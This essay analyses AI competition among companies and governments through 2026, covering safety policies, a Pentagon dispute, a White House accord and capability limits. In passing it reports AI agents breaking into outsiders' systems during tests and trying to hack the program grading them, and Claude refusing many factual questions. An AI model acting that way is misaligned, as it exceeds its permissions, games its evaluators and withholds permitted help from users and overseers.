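Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941, when nobody could rule one out and the consequences would have been terrible. It is harder to defend the Manhattan Project for carrying on later in the war, after its own intelligence unit had found that Germany was far behind. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as most American forecasters did with the Soviet bomb before 1949. A country that does so loses some of its lead, but a needless race brings dangerous weapons into the world sooner and may provoke the rival into building them too.

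Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of them are technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. The American government has not always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China could still be racing in secret, since a government with such a project would try to hide it. It might also start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was.

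Simulated crises suggest how a mistake could spread through a government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials would then have had fewer chances to ask whether the other side was really racing.

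## How AI companies and governments have behaved so far

The officials in those exercises were responding to an imaginary race, but since 2025 companies and governments have had to make similar choices with real products and rivals. Competition led one company to give up its main safety promise. But companies have also copied each other's precautions, and by late 2026 some were asking for limits on the whole industry.

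### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company defined several levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment applied whatever competitors did.

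Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell short in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

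Some of the other reasons had little to do with competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models showed too much knowledge of biology for the company to argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the best state hackers, were also beyond any single company. A monopolist would have had the same problems, so competition explains only part of the change.

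Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay until it is |
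| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation in most of the economic models. The second promise resembles the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could hold back two rivals, but that restraint works only if each rival can see what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

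The first promise somewhat supports the case for a monopoly, because Anthropic expects to be more careful when it is far ahead. But nobody has had such a lead, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would keep the promise. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether its lead was still significant. And a company can easily rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic lists three more versions of its own by the end of May.

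On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it, according to the center's *AISN #86*. They accused Anthropic of watering down its commitments, lobbying for self-serving regulation and racing to build superintelligence, and urged the public to reject what they saw as an attempt to accumulate power in the name of the greater good. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up. One signatory co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

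The Center also argues that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are almost its only funders, and that researchers therefore hesitate to criticise the company. If that is right, a company can weaken its critics without a monopoly on AI.

Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, listed reasons to doubt its caution, including $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of safety decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who recounts Amodei's answer in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Anthropic has paid for some safety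 measures while continuing to try to stay ahead of its competitors.

### The Pentagon dispute

At about the time Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The US Defense Department stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

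Competition made Anthropic's refusal much less effective. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI from several suppliers, which would protect a government from a company that had hidden loyalties in its models. But buying from several suppliers also helps a government get around a company that refuses to do something wrong. Which effect matters more depends on whether the government or the company is more likely to abuse its power.

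A monopolist could have refused more effectively, because the department would have had no other supplier. But the government would then have had a much stronger reason to take the company over. A monopolist might also have agreed to everything, and there would have been no competitor to set a different example.

Some customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days. A company with no competitors could not have benefited in the same way. The government also still needed Anthropic. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

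### What competitors have exposed, copied and given away

Competitors have sometimes agreed to look for faults in each other's AI. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Because both companies had agreed to the tests, the results provide little evidence of whether competitors would expose something a company wanted to hide.

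The most serious faults of 2026 came out in other ways. Four companies' models broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts:

| Company | Disclosed | How the break-in came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | The victim, the AI startup Hugging Face, had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Its staff found three break-ins after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
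| Meta | 5 August | Meta announced it and blamed a misconfiguration during testing by another firm |
| Google | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* asked about break-ins that had happened in May |

A victim, a newspaper and the companies' own staff uncovered the problems in these cases, and no leading competitor did. All three sources could exist alongside a monopoly. Competition may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI did, and admitting a fault is probably less embarrassing when a competitor has just admitted a worse one. Because there were four developers, it was also clear that the problem was not limited to one.

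There is better evidence that companies copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its first one, and that these policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei explained one way this happens in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, which gives scarce researchers some influence over safety.

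In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's employees. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace': Anthropic CEO urges AI slowdown* (2026). By December, Mowshowitz thought the companies were not providing everything they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Competition led OpenAI to match Anthropic's promise, but it also gave both companies a reason not to keep it fully.

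Open-weight models have done more to spread access. In November 2026, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The two Republican committee chairs investigating the practice called it a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. That difficulty also makes open weights a check on monopoly, because once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a government can easily take it away. But it also means nobody can recall a dangerous model. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leader, so they would be a weaker check if the leader's progress were speeding up.

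### Two models withdrawn, and a secret rulebook

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could control who used the most advanced AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as undefined. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Axios noted in July that Washington had restricted or delayed access to leading models twice within five weeks.

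Forethought's view that a government can overpower a private AI company looks right for now. Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world and still had to comply.

Competition among American AI companies may limit each company's power, but it provided little protection against the US government. Customers who lost Anthropic's models could switch to OpenAI's or Google's, but the government could have restricted those too, since it has authority over all three companies. The availability of foreign models does more to limit the government's power, because Washington can't withdraw them worldwide.

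President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models before their release. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and presented it to the leading companies three days later. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House planned to show the details only to a select group of companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that any other company would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the rules. Smaller developers complained, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

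In a letter dated 9 September 2026, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The Center for American Progress argues that Trump has in effect created a licensing system for powerful AI without clear authority from Congress, under which he decides who can have early access to new models and when the public can have them.

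Secrecy may be justified for some of the tests, since publishing them could help people cheat or build weapons. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules about who gets access and when. Senator McMahon made a similar complaint in 1949, when Congress didn't know how many atomic bombs the country had. Nobody has shown that the administration misused its early access to AI, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

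### Pacing the frontier

By the summer of 2026 the leaders of the three strongest companies, Demis Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, all wanted more regulation. Each published proposals within five weeks, and Axios found them remarkably similar. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the government to help build the tools it would need to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked for OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

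In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

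Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length, and a monopolist that paused too early would waste much of the time its lead gave it.

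Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei admits that the second step raises legal problems and would need government support. That step comes close to the common rule in Gan's model, though his plan would leave out China until the third step.

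Seventeen days later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that each developer of advanced models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
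2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These measures could catch some mistakes, such as a test environment with an open connection to the internet. But the accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves the race about as fast as before, as Gan predicted. It also has no penalties; Trump called it "morally binding". *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the accord doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to companies to press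 ahead and police themselves.

Trump also made clear that he still saw a race. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him as predicting a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. Calvin lists Anthropic's remark after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place" among the reasons to doubt the company. A company that believes this will find it hard to slow down unless its competitors do too, even if it sincerely wants to.

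Companies have sometimes slowed down alone, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Earlier in the year, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported that the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without regulation.

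According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but at most about a quarter of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. Competition among American companies therefore limits this kind of restraint more than competition with China does.

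The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company gave up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in twelve weeks the year before. Investors did not seem to mind, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

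### Whether limits would protect the leaders

Anthropic's opponents have long accused it of using safety to hold back competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said it had a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) rejected the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* because he thought Anthropic's leaders believed what they said. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June call for mandatory testing would revive the accusation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would kill off new companies that can't afford them, while Anthropic and OpenAI could easily pay.

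Anthropic's June proposal would exempt small startups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But Anthropic also wants a government agency to be able to withdraw dangerous models. Large open-weight developers would find such a rule much harder to obey than Anthropic would, because they can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

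Whether a limit protects the leader also depends on its design. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 80. If neither may improve by more than 10% a year, the follower will still be 20% behind in ten years. If nobody may go above 110 without proving that their model is safe, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's September plan includes limits on the rate of progress, which could preserve Anthropic's lead. His November essay also proposed blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without better safeguards, which would tend to reduce that lead.

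Critics also dispute who should set and enforce the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the company winning it to decide how to slow the race. The American Conservative reports that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A government could reduce these conflicts of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies for them.

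The companies had other reasons to talk about safety in the autumn of 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed to the approaching midterm elections and the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of human extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. The companies' motives don't settle whether the danger is real, since they can benefit from a warning that is true. But their pauses have so far lasted only weeks, so the record can't show what they would do if safety and profit conflicted for years.

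### OpenAI and Anthropic on capability limits

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and relax the limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, OpenAI thinks the company should have to show that it can monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI also wants companies to keep competing, because it thinks competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

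OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and published its own figures even though competitors could learn from them.

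Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could then stay within the limit while making its AI much better at hacking or AI research.

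The exchange gave each company a better idea of how advanced the other's models were, which should make mutual restraint easier. But a shared limit would need a measure that a competitor couldn't cheat on and someone to check it. OpenAI's proposal includes no figure for the first threshold and no penalty for crossing it.
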